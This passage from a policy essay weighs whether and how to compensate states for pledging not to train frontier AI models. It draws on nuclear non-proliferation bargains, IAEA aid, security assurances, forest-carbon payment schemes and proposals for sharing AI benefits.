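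H is even harder to estimate. MIRI's researchers would put it far above $50 billion, while someone who expects little danger from AI would put it near zero. It also depends on what the leading states do. A new entrant could restart the race if the United States and China have stopped frontier training, but one more country a few years behind them adds much less danger if they are still training. A pledge from Moldova is therefore worth more after the two leaders have made their own.

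Even if H is very large, pledges are worth no more than the cost of preventing the same number of entries another way. If $7.5 billion spent on pledges and $500 million spent on tracking chips would each prevent 1.5 entries, buying the pledges would waste $7 billion.

A state that expects to gain from frontier training will want more than k. If it would gain G by entering, the pledge costs it k + q × r × G. If G is $10 billion, a state with the same q and r would need $150 million, still well below the $500 million that others could pay. But states with more to gain are usually more likely to enter as well, so Canada's price would probably be much higher than $150 million.

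### Paying for what would have happened anyway

Additionality is how much a payment changes what its recipient does. In the example, 147 of the 150 states would have stayed out anyway and 1.5 enter despite their pledges, so only 1 per cent of the payments change what a state does.

Low additionality may be acceptable as long as the payment is small compared with the harm. A town that pays for smoke alarms in a thousand houses expects most of them never to detect a fire. The $50 million payment is a thousandth of the $50 billion harm.

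The payers could still do much better if they knew which states to pay. Suppose that 15 of the 150 states each have a 20 per cent chance of entering and the rest have no chance, so the average is still 2 per cent. Paying only the 15 would cost $750 million and prevent the same 1.5 entries, at $500 million each. Paying the rest would cost another $6.75 billion and prevent none. Some of the 15 would be easy to identify, since governments rarely hide large clusters or national AI programmes. But paying those governments more than the others would give other states a reason to build clusters or start programmes of their own.

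### Why capable states get the concessions

Governments that could build nuclear weapons have often obtained concessions for not doing so. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, a chapter of Spaniel's book *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), models mathematically when such deals happen and why they last. In the model, one state could build nuclear weapons, which would reduce a rival's power.

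Suppose the two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. The potential builder gets 30 without the bomb and would get 50 with it, but building and keeping the bomb would cost it the equivalent of 12 a year, leaving 38. The rival can offer it 40 for each year it doesn't build. The potential builder accepts because 40 is more than 38, and the rival keeps 60 instead of 50. Together they gain the 12 a year that the bomb would have cost.

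Neither state gains by breaking the deal. If the potential builder took the money and built anyway, it would end up with 38. If the rival stopped paying, the potential builder would fall back to 30 and start building. The payments therefore have to continue for as long as the threat does. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, emphasised this point in its account of an earlier version of the model.

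If the bomb cost 25 a year, the potential builder would have only 25 left after building it, less than the 30 it already gets, so it would not build and its rival would concede nothing. The rival also concedes nothing if it can credibly threaten to attack before the bomb is ready. Concessions go only to states between these extremes, for which, as Duck of Minerva explained, building is affordable but unattractive.

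On this reasoning, Lesotho should expect nothing in return for renouncing frontier training, because it would stay out anyway. A low threshold like MIRI's complicates this, because Lesotho could probably afford a $2 million training run that the threshold would forbid. But a model of that size would hardly alarm Washington or Beijing when better ones are free to download. A lower threshold makes a breach more likely but also less harmful, so it need not make the pledge worth more.

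The model assumes that the rival can see the potential builder at work, which is doubtful if the builder rents chips through a front company. Bargaining can also fail when a state expects to lose the ability to build later, a case mentioned in Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), the abstract of a talk by Spaniel. Such a state can't count on future payments, because by then it will no longer be able to threaten to build. Saudi Arabia might be in this position with frontier AI, because the United States could refuse its next export licence, so it might prefer to train a model while it still has working chips.

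Spaniel (2019), in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, counted more than five times as many states able to develop nuclear weapons as states that have developed them, and credited agreements with the difference. He probably gave agreements too much credit. His own model implies that some able states abstain without payment because building the weapons would leave them worse off, and Hymans argued that few leaders have wanted the bomb.

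A government that offers restraint in exchange for concessions has to convince others that it will build if they refuse and stop if they agree. The political scientist Tristan Volpe argued in *Threatening Proliferation* (2018) that greater capability makes the threat more believable but the promise less so. A state's bargaining position is therefore best when it first becomes able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and it gets worse as the nuclear programme grows.

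*Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015) gives examples on both sides of this peak. South Korea tried to bargain too early, when it had only a contract for a plutonium plant, and failed. Japan did better in the 1960s, when its leaders discreetly linked their nuclear future to the return of Okinawa. North Korea reached a deal in 1994 with a modest capability, but by 2007 its programme was much more advanced and it was reluctant to disable it. Volpe's later book, *Leveraging Latency* (2023), compares Japan, North Korea, West Germany and Iran.

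Volpe studied states that explicitly tried to trade their restraint for something, and left out Argentina and Brazil because they never threatened to abandon restraint. His cases help explain why some bargains succeeded and others failed, but they can't show how often states try to bargain. He also noted that most states never had the technology to try. Only a few dozen ever built enrichment or reprocessing plants.

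If his argument carries over to AI, the best time to bargain would be just after a country has acquired its first large cluster, when it could plausibly threaten to train a model but could still make its restraint believable by handing back the chips. Once its engineers had trained a strong model, returning the chips would reassure nobody, because they could have copied the weights and would still know the methods. The Emirates may already have passed the best time to bargain, which Lesotho is nowhere near reaching.

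### Rewarding the wrong thing

A treaty that paid states according to their capability would reward them for acquiring it. Suppose it paid $50 million to a state with no programme and $500 million to a state that could train a frontier model within a year. A government that could acquire that capability for $300 million would gain $150 million by doing so. It would gain more if it could later sell or rent out the chips.

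The nuclear record suggests that few governments would start a programme purely to be paid for restraint. Volpe accepts that states rarely seek enrichment or reprocessing technology "simply to accumulate negotiating chips", because doing so is expensive and risky. They usually start for other reasons and find out later that they can bargain with what they have built. However, a cluster of AI chips can earn rent from its first week, whereas an enrichment plant has few buyers, so building up an AI capability for the payment is cheaper and less risky than doing the same with uranium. The prospect of payment could also lead a government that already half wanted a national model to build one.

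A flat payment removes this incentive, but most of the money goes to states that would not have trained frontier models anyway. It also does less to restrain states that later become capable. A state might sign for $50 million when it has nothing to gain from frontier training, but if it could earn $200 million a year from its own model ten years later, the same payment would give it little reason to keep its pledge.

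The drafters could set each state's payment by its capability on a date before the negotiations began, so that building a cluster afterwards would earn nothing extra. This would stop most of the gaming, but it would underpay states that became capable later, and the treaty would need other ways to keep them to their pledges, such as inspections and the loss of chip supplies. That still seems better than a payment that grows with capability, since governments could plan around it as easily as around a subsidy.

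### Compliance costs

The most modest reason to pay a state that can't train frontier models is to cover the cost of keeping its promise. The state has to draft the law, register the chips and meet the inspectors. Paying for this would also make a refusal better evidence of the state's intentions, because cost would no longer be a reason to refuse.

The $50 million in the example is probably far too much for a country without clusters. Two part-time officials and some legal advice might cost Lesotho $100,000 a year, or $1 million over ten years. At that price, 150 pledges would cost $150 million, and each prevented entry would cost $100 million if q and r stayed the same. Even a pledge with a q of 0.01 per cent, which was a terrible purchase at $50 million, would be worth buying at $1 million. Malaysia would need much more because its data centres would have to be monitored.

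The most serious objection is that the money would pay for reports from places with nothing to report, when the same officials could do more good counting chips in Johor. This is a strong argument against large grants but a weak one against small ones, because laws and inspection rights should be in force before a cluster arrives. Governments might also inflate their bills, which the inspectorate could avoid by supplying the software, training and legal drafts itself.

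### Lost hosting income

A state that refuses to host frontier training may lose more than it spends on administration. The country with spare hydroelectric power and the offer of a 500-megawatt cluster gave up an expected $30 million a year, or $300 million over ten years. If compliance cost it another $50 million, it would want $350 million in all. That is still less than the $500 million the pledge is worth if q is 2 per cent and r is 0.5.

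But r falls sharply if the developer can go elsewhere. If nine times out of ten it would train the same model in another country, the refusal would prevent only a tenth as much harm and be worth $50 million, so nobody should pay $350 million for it. Compensating hosts makes sense mainly when nearly all the suitable ones have joined. But then the last few can hold out for a high price, because developers could still train models there. Publishing a single scale of payments at the start would weaken their position.

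Lost income is also very easy to invent. Any government could produce a letter from a company saying it was thinking of building a cluster, and the company would have no reason to refuse. Payers could insist on stronger evidence, such as a deposit for a grid connection, but a determined government and a friendly company could arrange that too. A guarantee of other business would be harder to abuse. If companies wanted to run existing models in the region, members could steer some of that work to hosts that had accepted inspection. Those hosts would then earn money from real customers, and nobody would have to estimate how much income they had lost.

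### Insurance against later entry

Other countries might pay Moldova today because of what it could do in 2045. The formula supports this reason to pay best, because most of the value of q × r × H comes from later entrants.

The state gets the money now but faces the temptation to build later, when the government that received the payment may be long gone. Its successors would have no financial reason to keep a promise already paid for in full. Spaniel's deals last because the payments stop if the state starts building, and an insurance payment would need the same feature.

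Payers could hold the money back until the end of the pledge. If they put $5 million a year into a fund earning 4 per cent, a state that kept its pledge for ten years could collect about $60 million. A government that broke the pledge in the ninth year would lose nearly all of that. This might stop a minister with a vanity project, but not a government that expected to earn $200 million a year by breaking the pledge. A poor country might also reasonably object that it needed the money now for hospitals.

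A country that later became able to train frontier models would be more likely to keep its pledge if the benefit it received in return grew more valuable as it used more AI. Losing access to cloud computing, for example, would do Sierra Leone little harm today, but a great deal once its banks and hospitals depended on it. The government would have the most to lose at about the time it could train a model of its own.

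### Fairness

Payment might also be owed as compensation for lasting inequality, apart from any value the pledge has in preventing entry. An AI treaty that allowed the United States and China to continue training would divide states permanently into two classes, as the NPT did. Even a treaty with a single limit for everyone would leave American and Chinese companies with the engineers, customers and wealth they had gained before it began. Moldova would have to give up pursuing the same gains permanently, in order to reduce a danger it had done nothing to create.

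If this argument is right, additionality doesn't matter. Moldova would be owed something even if it had no chance of training a frontier model, just as a neighbour is owed compensation for a closed footpath whether or not she planned to use it. The amount would depend on what states were giving up and who had caused the danger, and the formula could not be used to calculate it.

Moldova would also gain from the treaty, because a catastrophe would kill its people too. But that gain would come mainly from restraint by the leading countries, which are causing the danger, so it is an odd reason to ask Moldova to give something up without payment.

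A better objection is that money doesn't remove the inequality. Argentina and Brazil held out longer against the NPT than against Tlatelolco, which treats its members equally. Payment might make matters worse by suggesting that the poorer countries had sold their right to object. States that care about status would probably value equal rules and a vote on the training threshold more than cash. Those that care mainly about income may take the money, and it would be presumptuous to tell them not to.

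### What access to models is worth

Proposals for AI treaties more often offer access to technology than cash. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several of them and reports that sharing AI resources could attract states that are not at the frontier. Sharing might also suit the leading countries, some of which want more customers abroad. Under another plan in the review, member states would restrict trade in AI products with countries that had not met international standards. Members would give up little if nearly every country joined, because they would have to restrict trade only with those that refused.

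Both offers depend on how much better the members' models are than the open-weight models anyone can download. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A later check, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), found a similar gap, putting the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December.

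A state that refused the treaty would therefore get similar models free after a few months. If the best models would add $300 million a year to a small country's output, and models four months older would add 90 per cent as much, access to the best ones would be worth only the remaining $30 million a year. The gap may be growing, though. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that it could reach nine months for Chinese models, which include many of the best open-weight ones, because the United States has tightened its rules on rented chips and AI companies have made their models harder to copy by distillation. If models nine months old added only 80 per cent as much, access would be worth $60 million a year.

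The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months for an earlier model. Those months matter more than they would in translation or teaching, because a country's attackers can download the open models too. Epoch AI also found that one of these models could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A government with access to a stronger closed model could look for weaknesses in its hospitals and power grid before attackers with open models found them. This is probably the most attractive access to offer a small state, but the state could also use the model to attack others, so the companies would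 want to supervise its use.

A government that downloads a model for free still has to pay for the machines to run it. For many poor countries, computing power is a more useful gift than a better model. But chips that can run models can usually also train them, so a treaty that supplied them would bring some of its members closer to being able to train frontier models. Paying for a state's time on supervised machines abroad would give it most of the benefit without the means to break its pledge.

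The ban would itself make access to closed models finished before it more valuable than it is now, until other developers could match them. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 x 10^24 operations to train, nearly six times MIRI's limit. Under that limit, nobody could legally train another model with that much computation. Even if training methods became three times as efficient each year, developers would need about 1.6 years to match Kimi K2.5 with a permitted run, and longer to match the closed models. With a limit of 5 x 10^26, developers of open-weight models could keep catching up with companies that had reached it, and the offer of access would lose value.

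## What states that gave up little have been paid

No AI treaty has compensated anyone for restraint yet. But the NPT offered its non-nuclear members several benefits in return for their restraint, and some governments now earn money from forests that nobody was about to cut down. Such a benefit counts as compensation for a promise only if the state would not receive it without making the promise.

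### Nuclear trade and the exception for India

Most members of the NPT have never gotten a nuclear power station out of Article IV's promise of civil nuclear cooperation. Only about thirty countries generate nuclear electricity, and a standard reactor produces several times as much power as all of Lesotho uses.

At first, non-members could buy nuclear goods too. The NPT lets an exporter sell to a non-member as long as the goods come under safeguards, so India could buy fuel for one inspected reactor while it ran others without inspection. In 1992 the exporting countries' club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, closed this gap by agreeing to sell nuclear material and reactors only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, with an exception for the five nuclear-weapon states. The NPT's members endorsed the same rule at their 1995 conference and added that a buyer should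 have made a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. From then on, a country that wanted a nuclear industry had a commercial reason to join the treaty.

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to its export rules for India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. The group had been formed in response to the 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States pushed for the exception, partly because it wanted India as a counterweight to China. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and to continue its moratorium on testing. It kept its weapons and did not allow inspectors into the other eight reactors.

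Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest against the exception. They wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested again, a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology, and regular reviews. They gave way under American pressure, after India repeated its promise on testing. At the treaty's 2010 review conference, the non-aligned countries, which are more than half of its members, called for a complete ban on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty. Some members had also complained to Potter in private about the exception.

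Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the exception because India was not going to disarm and more of its reactors would now be open to inspection. He was right about the inspections, but India got the trade without making the promise that other countries had made to get it.

No member left the treaty in protest. This would be unsurprising if most of them had never wanted a bomb, since they would have lost their own access to trade and gained nothing by leaving. Any damage is more likely to appear in the next negotiation. A government that remembers India's example might reasonably wait to see what it could gain by refusing an AI treaty, especially if it has a large market and a powerful ally.

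### Aid from the IAEA

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, experts and equipment, has reached more non-nuclear members than any other benefit. In its budget for 2026 and 2027, the IAEA set a target of €98 million a year for voluntary contributions to the programme's main fund. With other donations, it expected to have about €129 million for the programme in 2026, compared with €171 million in its regular budget for nuclear verification.

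According to the IAEA, the programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, 36 of them among the least developed. If as many take part in 2026, they will receive an average of about €855,000 each, often less than the price of one modern radiotherapy machine.

Little of this aid relates to nuclear power. The EU (2026) listed the largest areas of spending in 2025 as health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security. In one typical project, technicians breed insect pests, sterilise the males with radiation and release them, so that wild females lay eggs that never hatch. In another, hydrologists use isotopes (variants of an element with different atomic weights) to work out where groundwater comes from and how old it is. The IAEA also helps hospitals treat cancer and has supported a laboratory in the Galápagos that measures microplastics in the sea.

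A country does not have to join the NPT to get this help. The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before the treaty existed, and any of its members may apply. *Who Gets What from IOs?*, Getmansky's study of how the agency distributes aid, found no formal link between an applicant's non-proliferation record and its right to aid. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2009 that India, Israel and Pakistan had all received aid. Neither the United States nor the IAEA had tried to exclude them.

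Conversely, at least 17 countries had promised not to build a bomb without gaining any right to apply. The IAEA had 177 members in 2024, including those three, so at most 174 of the NPT's 191 parties can have belonged to it.

On a strict view, then, the aid is not payment for the pledge, though donors have often talked as if it were. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1997) found that the United States and other major donors took part mainly to keep members' support for safeguards and the NPT. In *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, a speech he gave as an American assistant secretary of state, Ford (2018) presented the aid as a benefit that developing countries get from the non-proliferation regime.

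The recipients see this aid as owed to them. The G-77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, told the IAEA's board that spreading nuclear technology for development was the agency's main statutory function, and objected to making nuclear security a condition of aid. India's ambassador delivered one of the bloc's two statements that week.

Some of the aid seems to have bought cooperation, though not the pledge itself. Getmansky found that accepting the Additional Protocol, which allows more intrusive inspections, made a country more likely to receive aid, but only if its policy preferences were far from those of the United States. Serving on the IAEA's board had a similar effect. In some cases the amount of aid also rose. Countries close to the United States saw no such benefit, presumably because they would have cooperated anyway.

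The agency publishes what it gives but not what it refuses, so the evidence can't rule out that governments that have just accepted new inspections simply ask for more. If Getmansky is right, however, donors have used the aid much as they would under the pricing formula, to get concessions from governments that might otherwise have withheld them, and Lesotho's promise not to build a bomb would not have earned it anything extra.

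Recipients also complain about how the programme is funded. Contributions to the main fund are voluntary, and 50 of the IAEA's 177 members paid nothing towards it in 2024. The large donors have still been fairly reliable. The G-77 said payments for 2025 reached 99.6 per cent, but worried that total new resources had fallen while the number of recipients grew.

### Whether the aid helped weapons programmes

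Aid given in return for restraint can make restraint harder to keep. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's aid programme, the most widely available source of foreign nuclear help, which they said earlier research had ignored. They compared the aid that countries received with whether those countries were pursuing nuclear weapons. Countries that received aid for the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to be pursuing weapons.

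The aid may not have caused the programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with uranium, unlike one that wants only cancer clinics. Without records of who asked for what, it is hard to separate the effect of the aid from governments' motives for seeking it.

Other scholars doubt that civil nuclear help leads to weapons at all. Hymans (2011) argued from the case of Yugoslavia that it may often hold back weapons programmes in developing countries, because foreign training and contacts make it easier for the scientists they need to leave. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* attributes the weak connection between power stations and bombs largely to precautions taken by people who feared that one would lead to the other. For example, a country with a nuclear industry attracts more scrutiny and has more to lose from sanctions.

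Neither work answers Brown and Kaplow directly. Hymans wrote three years earlier, and an energy programme is much larger than an IAEA project. Both findings could be true if civil programmes are mostly harmless but the few governments that want weapons make good use of any help they get. In one example of what worried donors, the GAO reported in 1997 that the IAEA had set aside about $1.3 million to help Iran complete its Bushehr power reactor, which the United States strongly opposed.

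The danger is small for a country like Lesotho. Getmansky found that fuel-cycle aid went to relatively well-off members, while poorer ones were more likely to get help with health and farming.

### Security assurances

Non-nuclear members also wanted protection from the weapons they were renouncing. In June 1968, shortly before the NPT opened for signature, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 255. It welcomed the intention of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to help any non-nuclear treaty member that suffered a nuclear attack or the threat of one. Ten Council members voted for it, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained.

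Resolution 984 followed in April 1995, days before the conference that would decide whether to extend the treaty. The Council took note of statements by all five nuclear-weapon states that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members. Four of the five made an exception for a state that attacked them or their allies in alliance with a nuclear power. The resolution also invited governments to give the victim of a nuclear attack technical, medical, scientific or humanitarian help if it asked.

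Unlike IAEA aid, most of these assurances depend on NPT membership, though China promised never to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear state. But the assurances require very little of the five nuclear-weapon states. Help would have to come mainly through the Security Council, where an attacker with a permanent seat could veto it. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft Council resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine.

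Ukraine gave up far more than most members. It had a large part of the Soviet arsenal on its territory, though it never fully controlled the weapons. In 1994 it agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for assurances about its borders and security from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia broke those assurances in 2014. Lesotho's assurances have not been broken, but nobody was planning a nuclear attack on it.

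For decades, non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have asked for a treaty that would make the security assurances legally binding everywhere. The five nuclear-weapon states have accepted binding promises only region by region, as they did for Latin America under the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

### Credits for forests that were not under threat

Climate negotiators argue openly about paying for restraint that would have happened anyway, because they have had to deal with the problem in forest protection schemes. Under the usual scheme, a country earns carbon credits by cutting down less forest than it did before. Each credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air, and a company can buy the credit and count it against its own emissions.

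Credits for reducing emissions from deforestation do nothing for a country that has hardly cut any forest. Suppose one country emits 100 million tonnes a year from clearing forest and another emits 10 million. If the first reduces its emissions to 80 million, it can sell 20 million credits. The second has emitted far less all along, but it has nothing to sell if its emissions stay the same.

Specialists call countries of the second type "high forest, low deforestation". Credits are counted from a baseline level of emissions, and some crediting rules now raise the baseline for these countries by an allowance for the carbon in their standing forest. If the second country's forest holds 20 billion tonnes and the allowance is 0.05 per cent a year, its baseline rises from 10 million to 20 million tonnes. It can then sell 10 million credits every year without changing anything.

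Guyana, where forest covers about 85 per cent of the land, became the main test. In December 2022 the Architecture for REDD+ Transactions, which runs one such standard, issued Guyana about 33.5 million credits for 2016 to 2020. The American oil company Hess, which had a share in Guyana's offshore oilfields, agreed to buy 37.5 million credits from that period and later years for at least $750 million, or about $20 each.

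The obvious criticism is that much of this forest was in no danger, so the payments lack additionality. With credits, the result can be higher emissions as well as wasted money. If a company buys a credit for a tree that nobody would have felled and uses it to justify emitting a tonne, a tonne more enters the air than if the company had cut that tonne itself.

Defenders reply that the usual scheme rewards countries for past deforestation. A government that protected its forest gets nothing, while its neighbour gets paid for cutting trees down more slowly, which gives governments a reason not to protect their forests. *No Forest Left Behind* (da Fonseca and colleagues, 2007) added that if only countries with high deforestation are paid to stop, loggers and ranchers may move to the countries that are not paid, so intact forests could be cleared next.

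There is also some evidence from Guyana that payments reduced tree cover loss. Norway had promised it up to $250 million from 2009 for keeping deforestation low. *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss* (Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt, 2019) compared Guyana with a weighted combination of other countries that had followed a similar path before the payments. The paper estimates that Guyana lost 35 per cent less tree cover from 2010 to 2015 than it would have without the payments, avoiding 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Losses rose again after the payments ended.

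At the full $250 million, that comes to about $20 a tonne, a respectable price. One country is weak evidence, though, and gold mining causes most of Guyana's deforestation, so changes in the gold price could explain part of the pattern.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not apply easily to Moldova's promise not to train frontier models, because Moldova could not have trained one anyway. Guyana could have cleared its forest at any time with chainsaws and excavators. The displacement argument fits AI better, but mainly for hosting, since developers can move elsewhere as ranchers do.

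### A fund for standing forest

Brazil launched a different kind of payment, the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, at the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025. The plan is to raise $25 billion from governments and philanthropists and another $100 billion from private investors, and invest it all in bonds that earn more than the fund pays its investors. The fund would pay the difference to tropical countries, at about $4 a year for each hectare of standing forest.

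At about $4 a hectare, Guyana would receive about $72 million a year for its roughly 18 million hectares of forest. Satellite images would show how much forest it had lost, and each hectare cleared would cancel the payment for at least 100 others. If Guyana cleared 10,000 hectares in a year, it would lose about $4 million.

The fund pays mostly for forest that would have stood anyway, but it also makes each cleared hectare cost a country at least $400. That penalty might change behaviour, though it is doubtful that $400 is enough, since a gold miner can easily make more than that from a hectare. Countries that clear more than 0.5 per cent of their forest in a year would get nothing, which gives those near the limit a stronger reason to hold back.

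The fund avoids the worst problem with credits, because nobody gets to emit more in exchange for its payments. If the forest was never in danger, the donors have overpaid, but they have not made the climate worse. An AI treaty would also need to pay states without letting anyone train more in exchange. If states received tradable allowances for training computation, Moldova could sell an allowance it was never going to use to a company that would use all of it, and the treaty would have increased frontier training.

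Money has been slow to arrive. Governments had announced about $6.7 billion by the end of the Belém conference, much of it conditional. Forest countries would also be paid after private investors, so in a bad year for bond markets they could receive less than $4 a hectare however well they had protected their forests.

### What AI proposals offer

States outside the frontier have so far been offered technology, money, a say in decisions, and continued trade. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, divides the material benefits into AI resources such as computing power, access to finished AI systems, and a share of the financial proceeds. It also distinguishes the reasons a rich government might share them: to help poorer countries develop, to give those countries more control over their own technology, or to pursue geopolitical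 aims such as winning support for safety rules.

Why a government shares AI determines what happens to a state that refuses to promise anything. A government has reason to cut off a poor country for staying out of a treaty if it shares AI to win support, but not if it shares AI to reduce poverty.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop AI systems for people whom companies serve badly, using resources from its member states and international development programmes. It would give help mainly according to need. Membership might come with a restraint pledge, but the argument for the Collaborative doesn't depend on one. The paper also suggests, more tentatively, that shared access could reduce tension between states competing over AI, which comes closer to a bargain.

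Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a treaty that would set up a single multinational laboratory for advanced AI and distribute what it produced fairly among the participating states. A country that gave up frontier training would therefore get a share in the only frontier programme left, which is a closer match between what a state gives up and what it receives than anything in the NPT.

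MIRI's treaty couldn't include that offer, because its ban would leave no new frontier models to share. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The infrastructure would be useful to Sierra Leone, but American and Chinese companies already rent out computing power to almost anyone who can pay. Unless the treaty made computing power cheaper or denied it to outsiders, a signatory would gain little that it couldn't buy. The record of Resolutions 255 and 984 suggests that promises of security are worth having mainly when the great powers agree.

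*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing AI standards through trade. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, based on whether their AI rules met a common standard. Member states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised chips. Scholefield and colleagues report that the proposal suggests a threshold of 10^24 operations, the same as MIRI's.

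The plan works even on countries that could never train a frontier model, because it threatens something they already have. Moldova, for example, has a sizeable software industry that sells abroad and increasingly writes its code with AI, so it would have good reason to get certified. But certification requires a working set of rules as well as a promise. A poor country might be willing to promise and still fail the inspection, and the treaty would then punish it for having a weak civil service.

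A seat on a governing body is the easiest reward to offer, and outsiders cannot get one elsewhere. The IAEA's board has 35 members. Twelve are chosen for how advanced they are in nuclear technology and nearly always serve, while the other 23 are elected from regional groups for two years. Getmansky found that some countries received more aid while they were on the board, so a temporary seat can bring money as well as influence. Yet even this reward has not depended on a pledge of restraint, since India is one of the twelve and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

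The founders of an AI treaty would have to decide how much control to give away. Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in changing the rules, so that the executive council can act quickly, and they would begin with two governments. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the laboratory they propose to give influence to states that would otherwise be sidelined, but they accept that security checks might limit who could work there.

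| Offer | Who would get it | Would a state get it without a pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Help from a Frontier AI Collaborative | people whom companies serve badly | probably, since the test is need |
| A share of MAGIC's results | participating states | no, apart from results that leak or become public |
| Computing power for permitted uses, under Scher and colleagues' treaty | members | yes, if companies may still sell to outsiders |
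| Trade with members, under Trager and colleagues' plan | certified countries | it does now, but would lose it |
| A vote on the rules | members, if the founders agree | no |

The last column could change with the rivalry between the United States and China, each of which wants other countries to build on its own chips and models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered his government to promote exports of complete American AI packages, and Chinese developers give away many of their best models. While that competition lasts, neither government can demand a restraint pledge in exchange for something the other will supply without one. They could do so only if they agreed to withhold it together and the companies that publish open-weight models joined them.
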